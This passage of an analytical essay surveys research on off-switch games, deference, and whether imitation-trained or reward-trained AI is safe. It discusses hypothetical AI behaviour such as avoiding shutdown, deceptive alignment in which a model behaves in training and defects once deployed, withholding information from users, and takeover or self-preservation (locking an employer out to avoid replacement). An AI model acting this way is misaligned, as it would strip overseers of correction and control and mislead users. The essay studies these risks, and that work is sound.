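Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, examine this assumption, as well as the assumptions that the game lasts one round and that people decide rationally. They first extend the game to 100 rounds and give the machine two possible actions. When the machine proposes the first action and the person tells it to shut down, it learns that this action is bad. But the second action might still be good and 99 rounds remain, so the machine does nothing for one round and then proposes the second action.

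Letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down" can restore deference. If she had thought the second action worth trying, she would have said "wait", so the machine can now infer from a shutdown order that neither action is any good.

In longer games, the person also has to judge longer plans, so she is likely to make more mistakes. Freedman and Gleave suggest asking her to approve one small step at a time, but then she has many more questions to answer. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be practically useless. A commenter on their post points out that small steps can also be hard to judge. Few people could tell, for example, whether a machine should send a particular string of bits over the internet.

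The failures in their examples are fairly mild. A machine that doesn't ask before acting may still stop when someone tells it to, and the machine in the 100-round game paused instead of carrying out the action the person had rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating deference as a matter of degree and studying how much is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### What each side knows

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a woman wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the deletion program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and the table shows the value of running the program in each case.

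| Her computer | Program for version 1.0 | Program for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, she has to decide without knowing which program it has. She should refuse on version 1.0, where approving is worth −1 on average, and approve on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average value across both versions is then 1.

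They do better if the assistant runs the old program without asking and defers to her only when it has the new one. The old program is worth 1 on average. When the assistant asks, she can infer that it has the new program, so she approves if her computer runs version 2.0 and refuses otherwise, which is worth 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75. An assistant that serves her perfectly will therefore sometimes act without asking her, even though she is rational and asking carries no penalty.

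Giving the user more information doesn't always make the assistant defer more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always defers if the user knows only the first digit of the version number. If the user knows the whole number, the best joint plan is for the assistant to act alone with one of the two programs, and the average result rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which the assistant defers less after it loses information, or after it becomes able to send one more message.

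The assistant could solve the problem by telling the user everything it knows. She could then make every decision herself, and in the first example the average would rise to 2. This may be hard when the assistant knows far more than she can absorb.

In these examples, the assistant defers less because that gets better results for the woman. It is more troubling that people who infer nothing from being asked can make worse decisions when they know more. An assistant that could choose what they see might therefore have a reason to keep them less informed.

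### Goals acquired by copying

If an imitator accurately copies assistants who stopped when told to, it will also stop when told to, even if it could predict that the order was a mistake. It doesn't decide whether to defer by estimating what anyone prefers, so confidence in such an estimate can't make it less deferential.

Russell objects that an imitator may copy people's goals as well as their behaviour. The people who produced the training data for language models were pursuing goals when they wrote. Training is likely to produce something that resembles the process behind the data, by Occam's razor (the preference for simpler explanations), and that process includes goals. Russell therefore expects language models to acquire human goals and pursue them on their own behalf instead of helping people achieve them.

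His example is a chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it. Wanting to marry someone is an ordinary goal for a person, but he considers it deviant for a machine. Some goals refer to whoever holds them. If a woman wants to marry, be rich or stay alive, a machine that acquires the same goal will want these things for itself, just as the coffee-drinking robot wanted coffee for itself.

Other goals can be shared without this problem. If she wants a clean kitchen and the machine comes to want one too, she gets one. The same is true of curing a disease or slowing climate change, at least while she and the machine agree about how to do it. But a machine that has such a goal as its own has no reason to stop when she changes her mind. Russell warns that a machine with the fixed objective of preventing climate change might eliminate the people who cause it. So even a goal that anyone could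 share may be safer if the machine pursues it only because she wants it.

A marriage proposal from a chatbot is weak evidence that it has a lasting goal. A language model could write the same words because they are a likely continuation of a romantic conversation. The evidence would be stronger if the model steered unrelated conversations towards marriage, or changed tactics when one approach failed. Russell's argument also concerns what training is likely to produce, and simplicity alone doesn't show that a network will contain a goal in a form that can guide its behaviour in new situations.

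### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitators probably would not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let everyone die if they had it. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from any human. Training pushes the imitator to become indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how training would fail.

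Cohen and Hutter then restate and answer six such explanations. The computer scientist David Krueger suggested that "do this task as well as possible" is a simpler idea than "do this task as a human would". An imitator might learn the simpler idea and then take over the world to ensure the task succeeds. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator has to account for all its training data, and nobody in the data takes over the world to finish a task. A machine capable of taking over the world should also be able to distinguish the two ideas.

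Paul Christiano proposed a stranger possibility, which he thinks may be correct but isn't necessarily likely. A powerful predictor's hypotheses might include one in which its data came from intelligent beings in another world, who reproduce human behaviour in the hope that a predictor will copy them. At a crucial moment they would deliberately depart from human behaviour to serve their own interests, and the predictor would copy that too. Cohen and Hutter answer that those beings would still have to pick out human behaviour on Earth from everything else they could reproduce, so including them makes the explanation more complicated without improving its fit to the data.

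In a short story by Gwern Branwen, a model comes to believe that its own recent output is the beginning of a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continues accordingly. Cohen and Hutter point out that human authors can describe a takeover but don't know how to carry one out, so a machine that imitates those authors would write a plan that wouldn't work either.

The remaining explanations involve a part of the imitator that pursues a goal of its own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that predicting well requires deciding what to think about. In his argument, the part that makes these decisions aims to predict accurately, and it could do so better with control of more of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part needs to model only how its choices affect a calculation that ends with the prediction. None of its observations show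 its choices affecting anything outside the computer, so the simplest model that fits them leaves such effects out.

Yudkowsky later argued that a machine able to simulate human planning must be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept that it may, but they distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. A machine simulating someone who wants computers built might work out which emails that person would send, but nothing in the simulation sends them. The machine also only has to simulate human planning, which they describe as "a bit lazy".

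The last explanation adapts work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues on machines that deceive their trainers. Part of a network might imitate people perfectly during training so that training doesn't change it, then pursue its own goal once the machine is in use. Cohen and Hutter first object that this part would need a goal concerning the world after the next training update, and such a goal doesn't help predict human behaviour.

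Their second objection is that a deceptive part of the network would do almost nothing useful during training. Another part would have to predict what a human would do, and the deceptive part would only pass on the answer. A fixed connection could do that just as well, so training should gradually replace the deceptive part. They concede that the objection isn't conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built. They also note that the original work gave examples from reinforcement learning and none from imitation.

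These arguments are theoretical, and several depend on judgements about which explanation is simplest. The opening argument also has a gap, because no human has ever had the *opportunity* to take control of everyone else. Critics have pointed out that some people might take it. Cohen and Hutter can reply that few of those people would want humanity to die out, but this doesn't rule out a tyranny. A defender of imitation might add that there would be many imitators and their abilities would grow gradually, so no single one would be likely to gain such power.

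### Where the two sides disagree

Russell and his opponents both appeal to Occam's razor. Russell thinks the simplest imitator of goal-driven people would itself have goals. Cohen and Hutter can accept this, because an imitator with human goals may still be safe if it also pursues them in a human way.

A human assistant who wants to keep her job may complain or plead when she learns that her employer is about to replace her, but she probably won't lock her employer out of the house. An imitator that copied all of this behaviour would plead and then leave. One that learned only the goal of keeping the job, and pursued it without her restraint, might lock the door. Imitation would lead to the catastrophe in Russell's argument only if the imitator learned the goal without the restraint in this way, but Cohen and Hutter expect accurate training to preserve both.

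The two sides also differ over how much a record of human behaviour reveals about a machine's future circumstances. A program might make thousands of copies of itself or work far faster than any person, and no recording shows a person in that position. Cohen and Hutter assume that a sufficiently advanced imitator would still act as a human would.

Russell is also partly answering a different question from Cohen and Hutter, who defend imitators only against the claim that they would cause extinction. An imitator could still lie, manipulate people or propose marriage to them, since people do all these things. So Russell's example could be correct without contradicting Cohen and Hutter's conclusion.

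Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learners and other long-term planners, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human as possible. They consider long-term planners a serious threat and want regulators to restrict them. A machine that solves an assistance game exactly also plans over the long term and aims for the best possible result, so by their reasoning it would need close scrutiny. Russell considers it the safer design because its objective is to serve people. The disagreement is then about whether engineers are more likely to make a serious mistake in specifying the machine's beliefs or in copying human behaviour.

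### Assistants with both kinds of training

Language-model assistants are hard to use as evidence for either side because they are not pure imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell, 2025) describes all the leading language models as reinforcement learners that developers keep close to a base model trained only to predict. If such an assistant tries to avoid shutdown, the cause could be a goal it copied from people, the reward it received later, or both.

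Developers keep the assistant close to the base model by subtracting a penalty from its reward. The penalty, called the KL divergence, measures how far the assistant's probabilities differ from the base model's. If the base model gives an action a probability of one in a thousand, an assistant that always takes that action gets a penalty of log(1000), or about 6.9. It will still take the action if the extra reward is larger than the penalty.

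Cohen and colleagues show that keeping a reinforcement learner close to a base model that imitates people becomes an unreliable restraint when the learner is advanced, even if the base model is an ideal statistical predictor of someone trustworthy. So a machine that pursues a reward while staying close to an imitator may be unsafe even if pure imitation is safe. Russell and the two researchers who defend imitation agree on this.

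To separate the two possible sources of a goal, researchers could train two copies of one base model, one only on further demonstrations and the other with a reward for completing tasks. They could then test whether each copy would disable an off switch to finish its work. If both did, and the demonstrations contained no examples of it, the result would support Russell's view. If only the copy trained with a reward did, the result would favour Cohen and Hutter, though a test on today's models could not establish how a far more capable imitator would behave.
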